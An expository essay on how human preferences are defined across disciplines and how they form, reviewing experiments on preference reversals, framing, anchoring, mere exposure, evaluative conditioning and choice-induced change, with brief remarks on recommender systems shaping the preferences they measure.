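# How Human Preferences Are Formed, and the Case for Multidisciplinary Research on Preference Formation in AI

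## What is a preference, and do the social sciences agree on the word?

A preference is a comparative evaluation in which a person favours one option or state of affairs over another. People have preferences about food, jobs, neighbours, laws and even what sort of person to be, and many of these change over a lifetime. Economists, psychologists, sociologists and philosophers have all studied preference formation, which covers how people come to have their preferences and how experience, other people and institutions change them. Each field has worked largely in its own terms. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have joined them more recently, because much everyday software estimates what its users like and acts on the estimate. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, proposed a joint field, "Preference Science", to study how AI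 systems change preferences.

Such a field would have to start with the word "preference", because the disciplines use it differently. For example, if Ruth turns down a teaching job at the school in her home town for a better-paid job at a bank in the city, an economist, a psychologist and a sociologist might all say that she preferred the bank job, but each would mean something different.

### Ranking, liking and taste

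For an economist, Ruth's preferences are a ranking of her options. The basic relation is weak preference. Ruth weakly prefers X to Y if she prefers X or is indifferent between the two. Economists usually assume that the ranking is complete and transitive. Completeness means that for any two options, she weakly prefers at least one to the other, so she can always compare them. Transitivity means that if she weakly prefers the bank to the school, and the school to a post at a museum, she also weakly prefers the bank to the museum.

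Neither property always holds. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a person who cannot say whether she would rather see the pyramids of Giza destroyed or the giant panda extinct. This differs from indifference, because an indifferent person has compared the two options and judged them equal. The entry also describes 1,000 cups of coffee, each with one more grain of sugar than the last. Nobody can taste the difference between neighbouring cups, so a drinker may be indifferent between the cups in every adjacent pair and still much prefer the first cup to the last.

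Many economists nonetheless defend transitivity as a standard of rational choice, and their best-known argument is the money pump. Suppose a stamp collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A, and will pay 10 cents to swap a stamp for one she prefers. She starts with A and pays a dealer to swap it for C, then C for B, then B for A. She now has A again but is 30 cents poorer, and she would make the same trades again.

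If a ranking is complete and transitive, and meets some technical conditions that matter when the options are infinitely many, a number can stand for each option's place in it. That number is the option's utility. A utility function *u* represents Ruth's ranking when

u(X) > u(Y) if and only if Ruth prefers X to Y.

Ruth's ranking can be written as 3 for the bank, 2 for the school and 1 for the museum, or as 300, 7 and 0, because only the order matters. Earlier economists used "utility" to mean a quantity of pleasure. In the early twentieth century, Vilfredo Pareto objected that nobody could measure this accurately, and economists settled for the ranking. To say how much more Ruth likes one thing than another, economists need more evidence, which they usually get from her preferences between gambles. Suppose she is indifferent between the school job for certain and a gamble with a 60 per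 cent chance of a bank job that lasts and a 40 per cent chance of one that ends within the year. On a scale where the lasting bank job scores 10 and the short one 0, the school job scores 6.

Psychologists often mean something simpler by "preference". According to Franklin and colleagues, psychology treats preference sometimes as a decision and sometimes as a liking or disliking of a single object. A psychologist could ask Ruth to rate the school job from 1 to 7 without mentioning the bank. Her answer would express an attitude towards the school job without comparing it to anything. A researcher cannot safely infer her ranking of the two jobs from separate ratings, because people sometimes judge an object differently when they see it beside an alternative. Ruth might rate the school 6 and the bank 5 and still choose the bank when she considers both offers together.

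Sociologists tend to speak of taste, which many treat as a lasting disposition that people acquire from their place in society. The French sociologist Pierre Bourdieu called a set of such dispositions *habitus*. Upbringing and class instil them, and they then guide choices without much deliberation. On this view, Ruth's leaning towards the bank comes from her upbringing and class, as do her accent, her reading and her sense of what people like her do for a living. Sociologists are less interested in her individual choice than in the pattern across people who grew up in similar homes.

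The disciplines also differ over whether preferences are fixed. Standard economic models treat them as fixed and do not explain where they came from. Daniel Hausman, a philosopher of economics, sums up the typical economist's response to questions about their origin as "That's not my department" (Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*). Decision theory, the formal study of rational choice, also treated preferences as fixed for most of its history, according to the book *Preference Change* (2024). The opposite assumption is that preferences are endogenous, meaning that the economic or social conditions under study change them. In economics, *Endogenous Preferences* (Bowles, 1998) gathers models and evidence for this from anthropology, history, psychology and sociology. It counts values and psychological dispositions among the things that a society's economic organisation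 appears to shape, so its "preferences" are closer to the sociologist's dispositions than to a list of ranked options.

### Desires, beliefs, values and habits

A desire has one object, while a preference compares two. Someone offered two jobs may desire both, or neither, and still prefer one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes desire by its usual effects. For example, a person who desires tea will typically make herself a cup, and will feel the urge for one if she has to wait. Philosophers disagree about whether desire or preference is more basic, and *Preferences vs. Desires* (Schulz, 2015) calls the question overlooked. Decision theorists and economists mostly start with preference and explain desire in terms of it. *Preference as Desire* defends the reverse view, that preferences are comparisons between the strengths of desires. The dispute has some bearing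 on how preferences change, because if desires are more basic, the weakening of a single desire, such as the desire for money, can reorder many preferences at once.

Beliefs differ from desires and preferences in what would make them mistaken. Ruth believes that the bank is financially sound. If it is not, her belief is false, but her preference for secure work over insecure work does not become false. Philosophers call beliefs cognitive states, which represent how the world is, and desires and preferences conative states, which concern how the person would like it to be.

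Values are broader than preferences. Ruth might believe that work should be useful to other people, and apply that standard to jobs, to charities and to how she spends a Sunday. She can hold this value sincerely and still prefer the job at the bank if other considerations outweigh it. A preference need not follow self-interest either. Hausman points out that a voter can prefer one party to control the Senate even when she is rightly convinced that the result will not affect her own interests.

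Habit is the hardest of these to separate from preference, because both can produce the same behaviour. A habit is a learned tendency to repeat an action in a familiar setting, often without comparing options. In her first week at the bank, Ruth may compare the lunch places nearby and choose the one she likes best. A year later she goes there out of habit, without thinking, though the food may have got worse.

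### A new belief or a new want?

People rarely choose outcomes directly. Ruth chooses a contract, but she cares about the income, security and time with her family that it will bring. Her preference between the two contracts therefore depends partly on what she believes each will bring, and new information can reverse it without changing what she ultimately wants.

We can illustrate this with numbers from the scale in the gamble above. Suppose Ruth thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that the bank job will last. Its expected utility, the average of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities, is 0.8 × 10 + 0.2 × 0 = 8. The school job has a utility of 6, so she chooses the bank. Then she reads that the bank may close her branch, and her estimate falls to 50 per cent. This lowers the bank job's expected utility to 5, so she switches to the school, even though her utilities for the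 outcomes have not changed.

Suppose instead that she reads nothing. She still puts the chance at 80 per cent, but she has come to care less for city life and salary, so a lasting bank job now scores 6.25 on her scale instead of 10. Its expected utility is 0.8 × 6.25 = 5, the same as in the first case, so she switches in this case too. Anyone who saw only the two choices could not tell whether Ruth had learned something or had come to want something different.

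More evidence can sometimes separate a change in wants from a change in expectations. An observer could ask Ruth what she expects of the bank or, if the report about the branch was false, correct it and see whether she switches back. Even this can fail, because information sometimes changes wants as well as expectations. A person who hears that a colleague has died at his desk may care less about salary, though she has learned nothing new about what a salary buys. The ambiguity has also supported the sceptical view in economics that apparent changes of taste are really changes in information, prices or income.

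### Preferences from choices and from answers

Researchers collect two main kinds of evidence of preferences. They infer revealed preferences from what people do. Ruth took the bank job when she could have had the school job, so they infer that she preferred the bank job. Stated preferences are those people report when asked, in an interview, a survey or a rating. In 1938 the economist Paul Samuelson proposed defining preference in terms of choice, rather than just using choices as evidence, so that economics could dispense with mental states. Philosophers and economists still argue over his proposal.

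Hausman has been among its most persistent opponents. In *Preferences, Comparative Evaluations, and Reasons*, Hausman (2012) distinguishes four meanings of "prefer" in ordinary English. It can mean to enjoy more, as a dog enjoys ground beef more than dry food; to judge better, whether in one respect or in all; to favour, as when an employer gives some group of applicants a better chance of a job; or just to choose, as when a waiter asks a diner whether she would prefer the soup or the salad. He argues that preferences in economics are, and should be, judgments about which option is better in all respects, which he calls total subjective comparative evaluations.

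"Total" is the most important word in the definition. A partial evaluation ranks the jobs by one criterion, such as pay. Ruth's total evaluation includes everything she finds relevant, including her conscience and her mother's health, and leaves out only her beliefs and the constraints on what she can do. Hausman derives this from how economists use the concept. They assume that preferences, together with beliefs and constraints, determine choice. If moral commitment were separate from Ruth's preferences and could overrule them, her preferences, beliefs and constraints would not determine what she did, and the model would fail. "Subjective" means that she ranks the options as she understands them. An "evaluation" need only be a ranking that influences choice, and part of it may rest on a whim.

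Hausman refuses to equate preference with choice mainly because choice also depends on belief. He borrows a case from the philosopher Francesco Guala, in which Tony and Vincent both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent prefers it to Pizza Vesuvio. Tony prefers Vesuvio but wrongly thinks it is closed. They do the same thing despite having opposite preferences. Johanna Thoma, a philosopher who defends the choice-based view, replies that the theorist should describe the options as each man sees them, so Vesuvio was not one of Tony's options. Hausman answers that the two men then no longer make the same choice, and that no one could tell what either chose by watching him. His answer seems right, at least against anyone who equates preference with choice because choices are observable.

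Hausman's account cleanly separates wants from beliefs, and without that separation we could not tell apart the two versions of Ruth's change of mind. The account also allows for preferences over things a person never gets to choose, such as who wins an election. But it idealises a good deal. Hausman insists that no human being can have a complete and transitive ranking of everything relevant, though he regards it as a tolerable approximation when the options are few and the setting is stable. *What Preferences Really Are* (Angner, 2018) denies both that economists use this conception and that they ought to, and argues that economics does not need an explicit definition of preference. The more serious problem for studying how preferences form is that a total evaluation comes at the end of the process. Hausman concedes that it is a poor tool for understanding deliberation, and that theories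 in which people construct their preferences challenge the standard model of choice.

Franklin and colleagues, by contrast, define preference broadly, as any mental process, whether conscious and reflective or unconscious and automatic, that brings about a sense of liking or disliking for something. They draw on behavioural science, particularly the COM-B model, which explains behaviour by capability, opportunity and motivation. The model divides motivation into a reflective part, which includes attitudes and beliefs, and an automatic part, which includes desires, emotional reactions and habits. Franklin and colleagues count both parts as preference, so Ruth's preferences include her considered view of the two careers and the small lift she feels when she sees the bank's lobby.

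This breadth is useful to anyone worried about outside influence. An advertiser or an app may change a person's moods and routines without changing their considered rankings, and under a definition limited to those rankings, this would not count as a change in preference. But the breadth also blurs distinctions that a science of preference change would need. The definition refers to a process that produces liking, whereas economists and most philosophers mean the resulting state, so it becomes hard to tell a preference from its cause. The definition also does not require a comparison, so completeness and transitivity have nothing to apply to. And if habits are preferences, any technique that gives people a new habit changes their preferences by definition, when experiments ought to test whether it does. For that reason, the comparative sense is the safer default, with desires, moods and habits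 named separately as things that may cause a preference or result from one.

The disciplines agree on little more than that a preference belongs to someone and concerns what that person favours. Their differences matter in practice for AI because many systems learn from choices and ratings. A recommender system, which is software that selects or ranks content for each user, typically treats clicks, plays and "likes" as evidence of what the user prefers. Its selections then influence what the user does next, and that behaviour can create new preferences, so the system may be changing the preferences it is measuring.

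## Do people have preferences before they are asked?

An economist who infers from Ruth's choice that she preferred the bank assumes that she had a preference before she chose. Many psychologists doubt this. They argue that people often form a preference while choosing or answering a question, from whatever reasons and comparisons come to mind, and they call the result a constructed preference. If Ruth had never thought about banking before the offer came, her choice might have depended as much on the recruiter's wording, or on which offer she read first, as on anything she wanted beforehand.

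Experiments can test this by asking people to compare the same two options in different ways. People who consult a ranking they already have should put the options in the same order however they are asked, while people who work out an answer on the spot may order them differently depending on the question.

### Choosing one bet and pricing the other higher

Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, showed people pairs of bets. One bet in each pair was likely to win a little, and the other was unlikely to win much. In one pair, the safer bet gave a 99 per cent chance of winning $4 and a 1 per cent chance of losing $1. The long shot gave a 33 per cent chance of winning $16 and a 67 per cent chance of losing $2. Their expected values are almost identical:

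Safer bet: 0.99 × $4 − 0.01 × $1 = $3.95

Long shot: 0.33 × $16 − 0.67 × $2 = $3.94

In the first experiment, 173 male undergraduates chose between a safer bet and a long shot in each of several pairs. After about an hour of other work, they saw the bets again, one at a time. They imagined owning a ticket to play each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student who preferred the safer bet should have asked more for it, but 127 of the 173 asked more for the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. Psychologists call this a preference reversal.

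The students were probably not indifferent between the bets, because they also rated how strongly they preferred each bet they chose, and their ratings were just as strong for the choices they later reversed. Carelessness is also an unlikely explanation. Lichtenstein and Slovic calculated that random slips would have produced mismatches in both directions about equally often, but 42.5 per cent of responses combined choosing the safer bet with pricing the long shot higher, and only 3.1 per cent did the opposite.

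A later experiment gave 14 students careful individual instruction, real bets on a roulette wheel and three attempts at every answer. Eleven still reversed some of their preferences. When the experimenters pointed out the inconsistency, six of the eleven soon changed an answer, three did so only after seeing how a money pump could exploit them, and two refused to change anything. Lichtenstein and Slovic transcribed part of an interview with one student who had three times chosen a 35-in-36 chance of winning 400 points over an 11-in-36 chance of winning 1,600. His final selling prices were 400 points for the safer bet and 550 for the long shot. If the bets were worth that to him, someone could sell him the long shot for 550 points, trade him the safer bet, which he preferred, for the long shot, and then buy the safer bet back for 400. He would lose 150 points without having played either bet.

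Lichtenstein and Slovic's explanation was that people think differently when they price a bet than when they choose between two. A price is an amount of money, so people start from the prize and adjust downwards for the odds and the possible loss, usually by too little. The safer bet needs hardly any adjustment because it nearly always pays, while the long shot needs a great deal. On average, the students priced the safer bets 7 cents below their expected value and the long shots $3.56 above it. When people choose between two bets, they have no obvious starting number and can compare the odds and possible losses directly.

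People can overlook parts of a bet when they choose, as well as when they name a price. This matters because an economist could argue that Ruth's choices still show what she wants, and that people are simply bad at naming prices. In an experiment with 49 pairs of bets, in which people named buying prices, they chose the safer bet 73 per cent of the time when the long shot carried the bigger possible loss, but only 34 per cent when it carried the smaller one. The size of the prize affected their prices but had almost no effect on their choices. This makes it hard to treat either method as the true measure of what people want.

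The economists David Grether and Charles Plott suspected that the effect would not survive proper controls. *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979) reports their experiments, "designed to discredit the psychologists' works as applied to economics". Among other things, they paid people according to their decisions and checked whether sellers were asking high prices out of bargaining habit. The reversals persisted and seemed to become more frequent when real money was at stake, though economists have since questioned the measure behind that comparison. Lichtenstein and Slovic had also found reversals among experienced gamblers in a Las Vegas casino, so the effect was not limited to students playing with imaginary money.

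### Two descriptions of one outcome

Preference reversals occur when the task changes from choosing to pricing, but framing effects need only a change of wording. In 1981 Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to imagine a disease that would kill 600 people unless the government acted. One group chose between a programme that would save 200 people and a programme with a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody. In this group, 72 per cent chose the first programme. A second group chose between a programme under which 400 people would die and a programme with a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds chance that 600 would. In this group, 78 per cent chose the gamble, although both groups were offered the same two programmes.

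*Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026), a paper on how AI systems influence human preferences, cites a medical example in which people favour a treatment more when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die. Nobody has to put a dollar value on anything here, so difficulty with pricing cannot be the cause. But the two wordings may convey different information. In the disease problem, some people may take "200 will be saved" to mean at least 200, which would make the certain programme better than the gamble. That reading probably accounts for part of the effect. When the Many Labs project repeated the disease problem in 36 samples in 2014, it found the effect again, but weaker than in 1981.

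### Prices from a social security number

In both kinds of experiment, people were responding to something relevant, such as a prize or a death toll. In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec tested whether an irrelevant number could change what people would pay. They showed 55 business students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard, with an average shop price of about $70. Each student wrote whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security number, then stated the most they would pay for it.

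The students could end up actually buying the items, and the procedure gave them a reason to state the true maximum they would pay. The experimenters drew a price at random, and a student whose stated maximum was at least that high bought the item at the random price. If a student valued a keyboard at $30, saying $50 could mean having to buy it for $45, and saying $10 could mean missing the chance to buy it for $20.

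Students whose numbers were in the top fifth offered $56 on average for the keyboard, against $16 for those in the bottom fifth. Psychologists call such a starting number an anchor. But the anchor had little effect on how students ranked the products. More than 95 per cent valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball, and the better wine above the ordinary one. The three researchers called this combination "coherent arbitrariness". The overall level of a person's prices is arbitrary, but once it is set, the person prices other things sensibly in relation to it. An economist who saw only these sensible relative prices could easily conclude that they came from stable preferences.

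Shoppers might be unsure what owning a keyboard will be like, so Ariely and colleagues tested an experience that people could sample in full, a high-pitched scream through headphones. In one experiment, 132 people heard it for 30 seconds. Some then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, while others considered 50 cents. Everyone then named the smallest payment they would accept for further screams of 10, 30 or 60 seconds. People who had considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups asked for more when the sound was longer, and their prices did not converge over nine rounds of listening and pricing.

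Another of the experiments used three different sounds, with an anchor before each. Half of the 44 participants saw the anchors in the order 10, 50 and 90 cents, and half in the reverse order. By the third sound everyone had seen all three numbers, yet those who had started at 10 cents asked for 45 cents and those who had started at 90 asked for 63. The first price people gave had evidently become a precedent for the later ones, at least for the 25 minutes that the experiment lasted. If they had treated the anchors as information, the order should not have mattered, and if the latest number had dominated, the group that had just seen 90 cents should have asked for more than the other group.

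In a version with longer sounds and social security numbers as anchors, people with high numbers asked for $5.76 on average to hear the sound, while people with low numbers asked for $3.55. They then ranked the sound against other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk was off. The anchor had changed the price people asked for but made no difference to the ranking, which limits how much this evidence shows about preferences between one experience and another.

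### Weaker results on repetition

Later experiments have mostly found much smaller effects. *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), by Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, reports a repeat of the shopping experiment at the University of California, Los Angeles, with similar goods but with computer-generated random numbers in place of social security numbers. (WTP is willingness to pay, the most a buyer would give, and WTA is willingness to accept, the least a seller would take.) Among 79 people naming selling prices, the correlation between anchor and price ranged from −0.11 to 0.21 across the six goods, compared with 0.32 to 0.52 in the original. Among 78 people naming buying prices, all the correlations were close to zero. Zacharias Maniadis, Fabio Tufano and John List repeated the annoying-sound experiment and also found a smaller effect, which was not statistically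 significant.

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020), the broadest summary, combined 53 studies and found an average correlation of 0.27 between anchor and price. The correlation was 0.42 when the anchor had some bearing on the product, such as a price that another customer had supposedly paid, and 0.21 when the number was openly random. Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in prices associated with the anchor, so a random number accounts for about 4 per cent of the differences between people's prices. In the 2003 shopping experiment, the share was between 10 and 27 per cent, depending on the product. The studies differed widely, and some small studies with weak results may not have been published, in which case even 0.21 is too high.

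Field results have weakened too. *A field experiment to estimate the effects of anchoring and framing* measured what residents would pay for equipment to manage water runoff. According to FORRT's catalogue of replications, a 2025 repeat of the study found an anchoring effect of 3.4 per cent, with a margin of error that included zero.

Arbitrary numbers do seem to affect what people will pay, but usually by less than the threefold differences reported in 2003. This weakens the claim that people enter a shop with no idea what things are worth to them. It matters less for the broader claim that people construct their preferences when asked, because preference reversals and framing effects rest on separate evidence that has held up better.

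### How the order of questions changes the answer

These findings don't explain how a preference takes shape in someone's head. Eric Johnson, Gerald Häubl and Anat Keinan proposed one account in 2007, called query theory. They designed it to explain the endowment effect, people's tendency to ask more for a thing they own than they would pay to get it.

Suppose Ruth's new employer gives her a mug, and a colleague without one offers to buy it. To decide on a price, each of them silently asks what the reasons are for having the mug and what the reasons are for not having it. People answer such questions one at a time, and the situation determines which comes first. Ruth has the mug, so she begins with reasons to have it. It is a good size, and it reminds her of her first week. Her colleague has the money and begins with reasons to do without the mug, such as a full cupboard at home.

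The order matters because people put more effort into the first question and think of more reasons in response to it. Those reasons then make it harder to recall reasons for the other question. By the time Ruth asks herself why she might not want the mug, few reasons come to mind. She and her colleague each set a price using the reasons they have, and Ruth's price is higher.

To test this, Johnson and his colleagues asked buyers and sellers to list their thoughts as they settled on a price. They scored the order of each list with the formula

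score = 2 × (median position of value-lowering thoughts − median position of value-raising thoughts) ÷ number of thoughts.

If Ruth lists three reasons for the mug and then three against, the median positions are 2 and 5, and her score is 2 × (5 − 2) ÷ 6 = 1. The opposite order would score −1. Sellers scored higher than buyers, as the theory predicts. This alone would be weak evidence, since people might set a price first and find reasons for it afterwards. The stronger test was to tell people which question to answer first. When sellers began with the drawbacks of owning the item and buyers with the attractions, the gap between their prices shrank or disappeared.

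Ruth already had her memories of the first week and her opinion about the size of mugs before anyone made an offer, which is consistent with query theory. She had not yet settled on a valuation, and the order of the questions influenced which of her own reasons went into it.

### Do practice and experience uncover a real preference?

Plott, who had failed to eliminate preference reversals, later attributed such results to participants' inexperience. Under his 1996 discovered preference hypothesis, people have stable preferences but need practice to act on them. They respond impulsively to an unfamiliar task at first. With repetition, feedback and real stakes, they learn how the task works and what they want from it, and their choices become consistent.

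Some evidence supports this. In *The preference reversal phenomenon*, Grether and Cox (1996) compared people's decisions inside and outside markets while varying incentives, repetition and feedback. Reversals became less common, as Collins and James (2015) note in a review of earlier work. In some experiments with repetition, the remaining reversals go in both directions about equally, as they would if they came from ordinary error.

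But prices in an auction can also settle because people see what others bid and copy them. An experimenter can tell discovery from copying by starting separate groups from different anchors. If people are discovering what a sound is worth to them, the groups should end up near the same price. Ariely and colleagues ran this test with 53 students, who bid against one another in groups of six to eight for payment to hear the scream. Bids drew closer together within each group, but the groups that started from $1.00 stayed well above those that started from 10 cents, with average bids of $2.11 and 67 cents for a 60-second scream. This directly challenges Plott's hypothesis, although the evidence comes from eight small groups and a kind of anchoring that others have struggled to reproduce.

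The evidence on stakes is no clearer. In the studies that Li and colleagues combined, the average correlation was 0.31 when nothing was at stake and 0.16 when every participant made at least one decision with real consequences. After adjusting for other differences between the studies, they found no detectable effect of incentives, but only eight studies had real consequences for every participant.

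Itamar Simonson, a marketing scholar, raised a separate objection in 2008. He argued that researchers had overstated how much people construct their preferences because they studied situations where context matters most, such as a choice between two closely matched products on a list. He argued that people also have inherent preferences, which may lie dormant until they encounter the thing in question. For example, someone who has never tasted coriander has no opinion of it, but she may already be disposed to find it soapy. If so, she will find it soapy when she first tastes it, however the menu describes it.

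This seems right about coriander but doubtful as a general rule. *Tom Sawyer and the Construction of Value* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2005) reports three studies in which some people could not tell whether an experience was good or bad even after sampling it. The idea of inherent preferences is also hard to test. If a person's liking appears only after she has tried something, an observer needs further evidence that the liking existed beforehand and was not created by the first experience. Agreement between people who first tried the thing in different settings would be one example of such evidence.

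### When construction is strong and when it is weak

Ariely and colleagues explain their results by proposing that a person often has a range of acceptable prices for a thing rather than an exact price. Both sides can accept this. Someone who would pay between $5 and $30 for an ordinary bottle of wine will buy it at $3 and refuse it at $60, whatever number she has just seen. At $25, an anchor or a salesman's phrase can sway her decision because her existing preferences do not settle it. How much of her preference she constructs when asked therefore depends largely on how wide her range is.

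Anchors should have less influence on the prices people give for familiar goods. A person who buys the same coffee every morning knows what she will pay for it, while few people have ever put a price on hearing a scream. Fudenberg and colleagues favour this explanation because they found no anchoring when people priced simple lotteries, which they regard as more familiar than the goods. But Lichtenstein and Slovic found preference reversals with lotteries, among casino gamblers as well as students, so familiarity cannot be the full explanation. How easily people can calculate a lottery's value may matter more. The lotteries in the 2012 experiment had round numbers, and people could work out that a 25 per cent chance of $100 is worth about $25. Their average selling price was $28. An earlier experiment used a lottery that was harder to value, a 17 per cent chance of $287 and otherwise $18.50,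 and found a correlation of 0.45 between anchor and price.

People also construct their preferences more when a choice involves a hard trade-off. Nearly everyone valued the better wine above the ordinary one, because it was better on the one point that mattered. With the bets, people had to weigh better odds against a bigger prize, and few people have a fixed rate for trading one against the other. Most have to settle on a rate during the task, and the task influences which rate they settle on.

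Kanwal and Tran conclude from this research that any attempt to measure a preference also helps to form it. This is too strong for preferences like the morning coffee, but about right for decisions like Ruth's. She would have turned down the bank if it had offered half the salary, however the recruiter described the job. But she had two good offers, one better paid and the other nearer her family. She had probably never decided how much money a weekend at home was worth, so the order in which she thought about the offers could have determined which one she chose.

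## How do exposure and a person's own choices change what they like?

After a year at the bank, Ruth may like banking more than she did when she took the job. She has had time to get used to it, she associates it with colleagues she likes, and she knows that she gave up the school for it. Psychologists have studied each of these as a possible cause of liking. Economists have studied behaviour instead, paying people to do something for a few weeks and checking whether they continue after the payments stop.

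### Liking what is familiar

People often come to like a thing more after meeting it several times, even if nothing good or bad happens when they do. Psychologists call this the mere exposure effect. The social psychologist Robert Zajonc began with correlations in *The Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968). American high-school students tended to prefer flowers whose names were more common in print, with a rank correlation of 0.89. Roses ranked first and cowslips near the bottom. Zajonc recognised that this did not show which was the cause. People may like roses because they see so many of them, or growers may plant many roses because people like them.

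In his experiments, Zajonc controlled how often people saw each item. In one, he told 72 participants they were learning to pronounce foreign words, and showed them invented "Turkish" words on cards for about two seconds at a time. Some words appeared once and others 2, 5, 10 or 25 times. He rotated the words between participants, so that one person saw a word once and another saw the same word 25 times. He then said the words were adjectives and asked participants to guess how good or bad each one's meaning was. All 12 words got better ratings from people who had seen them at least five times than from people who had seen them twice or less.

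Practice in pronouncing the words might have made them more pleasant, so Zajonc ran the experiment again with Chinese-like characters, which participants only looked at. The effect appeared for 11 of the 12 characters. He also used yearbook photographs of male students and asked participants how much they might like each man. The effect appeared for 9 of the 12 photographs. Ratings of the words and characters rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to two raised them about as much as going from ten to twenty. A few more exposures to something already familiar should therefore hardly matter.

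In Robert Bornstein's 1989 meta-analysis, the average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, so exposure accounted for about 7 per cent of the variation in liking. Researchers later fitted 268 curves to data from 81 articles and found that liking rose with exposure at first and then fell, in an inverted U. This held for things people saw but not for things they heard. Szpunar, Schellenberg and Pliner, though, found that people who listened closely to the most realistic pieces of music liked them more at first and then less, while people who heard music incidentally preferred the pieces they had heard more often.

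Experiments tend to find reliable effects of repeated exposure at around 10 presentations, and some have found reversals at 30 or more. *Headlines win elections* used 40 presentations in an invented election campaign, which made it a hard test of its theory. Participants still preferred the candidates whose names appeared more often, except when the news about them was clearly negative.

The effect of exposure also depends on how pleasant something is at first. Delplanque, Coppin and colleagues (2015), in *The mere exposure effect depends on an odor's initial pleasantness*, had people smell the same odours in several sessions. Neutral and mildly pleasant odours came to seem more pleasant, while unpleasant and very pleasant ones seemed the same as before. Timing can also determine whether exposure increases liking. In *When twice is better than once*, people liked repeated items more only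 if other items came between the repetitions.

Some careful experiments have found that repeated exposure had no effect on liking. Chow, Rhodes and colleagues hoped to help people moving into care homes by showing them photographs of staff and residents in advance. They first ran four online experiments, reported in *Absence of a Mere-Exposure Effect in Older and Younger Adults* (2022), each with more than 90 people and faces that appeared up to seven times. Repetition did not increase liking among older or younger participants. In each experiment, the data were at least 16 times more probable if repetition had no effect than if it had one. The researchers suggest that faces may be unusually resistant to the effect because of their social importance. Most participants had also noticed the repetition.

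Psychologists disagree about why repeated exposure sometimes makes people like a thing more. Zajonc thought that people are wary of anything new and relax when it turns out to be harmless. As evidence, he reported that participants' skin responses to a new word, a sign of arousal, shrank over the first seven or eight showings. Others think that repetition makes a thing easier to take in, and that people enjoy the ease or mistake it for liking. Mrkva and Van Boven (2020), in *Salience Theory of Mere Exposure*, argue that people like a repeated item more because it stands out from the items around it. They varied how often an item appeared and, independently, how often the other items did. When an item appeared nine times, people liked it more if the other items appeared fewer than nine times, and the absolute number of showings had no significant effect. If they are right, how much people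 like a song on the radio depends more on how often it is played relative to other songs than on its total number of plays.

### Liking by association

Evaluative conditioning pairs a neutral item with something people already like or dislike, whereas mere exposure presents the item alone. An experimenter might repeatedly show an unfamiliar logo with a picture of a puppy or a wound. Participants then rate the logo by itself, and their rating usually moves towards how they feel about the picture. Advertisers rely on the same process when they put a car beside a beautiful coastline.

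The main meta-analysis, *Evaluative conditioning in humans* (Hofmann, De Houwer and colleagues, 2010), covered 214 studies and found an average Cohen's *d* of 0.52. Cohen's *d* is the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how much individual scores vary. When *d* is 0.5, a random person from the higher-scoring group scores above a random person from the lower-scoring group about 64 per cent of the time. The effect of conditioning grows with the number of pairings but levels off after about 20, according to an earlier experiment that Walther, Weil and Langer (2011) describe.

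If conditioning works on people who don't notice the pairing, advertisers could change their tastes without giving them any chance to object. A well-known experiment from 2001 seemed to show conditioning in people who had not noticed the pairing. When researchers repeated it with 1,478 adults, they found a small effect among people who counted as unaware by the original test, but none when they used stricter tests of awareness. Hofmann and colleagues also found stronger effects in people who knew which items had been paired. There is therefore good evidence for conditioning, but only weak evidence that it works without people noticing.

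Experiments on conditioning need unpaired items for comparison, because ratings change even without pairing. In *A conditional judgment procedure for probing evaluative conditioning effects*, the ratings of paired items moved towards those of whatever they had appeared with. Among the unpaired items, those with the highest first ratings fell and those with the lowest rose. This is regression to the mean. An extreme first rating is usually partly due to chance, so the next rating tends to be closer to the average.

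Babies learn to like flavours very early, and here exposure and association are hard to separate. Flavours from a mother's diet pass into the amniotic fluid and her milk. In a 2001 study, Julie Mennella and her colleagues randomly assigned pregnant women to drink carrot juice late in pregnancy only, while breastfeeding only, or not at all, with water in place of juice the rest of the time. The women had these drinks four days a week for three weeks late in pregnancy and again for the first two months of breastfeeding. When the babies later ate cereal, those exposed to carrot in either period made fewer negative faces at carrot-flavoured cereal than at plain cereal. Babies whose mothers drank only water reacted to both cereals the same way.

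The experiment was small, and the babies who knew the flavour did not eat significantly more of the carrot cereal. But random assignment rules out the alternative explanation that mothers who like carrots pass on the taste through their genes or their cooking. The experiment doesn't show how babies learn to like the flavour. A baby who tastes carrot in milk is also being fed and held, and may come to like the flavour through that association as well as through familiarity.

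### Liking what one has chosen

Ruth's choice may itself have changed what she likes. Two theories predict this. Leon Festinger's theory of cognitive dissonance, from 1957, holds that people feel discomfort when their thoughts and actions conflict, and change their attitudes to relieve it. The school's good points conflict with Ruth's decision to turn it down, so she may come to think less of the school and more of the bank. Daryl Bem's self-perception theory, from the 1960s, explains the change without discomfort. Bem argued that when people's feelings are vague, they work out their own attitudes much as they would a stranger's, by looking at what they did. Ruth sees that she picked the bank and concludes that she must like banking.

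Jack Brehm published the classic experiment in 1956. Women rated household products, chose one of two that they had rated similarly, and then rated them all again. On average, they rated the chosen product higher than before and the rejected one lower. Psychologists call this widening gap the spreading of alternatives, and for half a century they took it as proof that choosing changes preferences.

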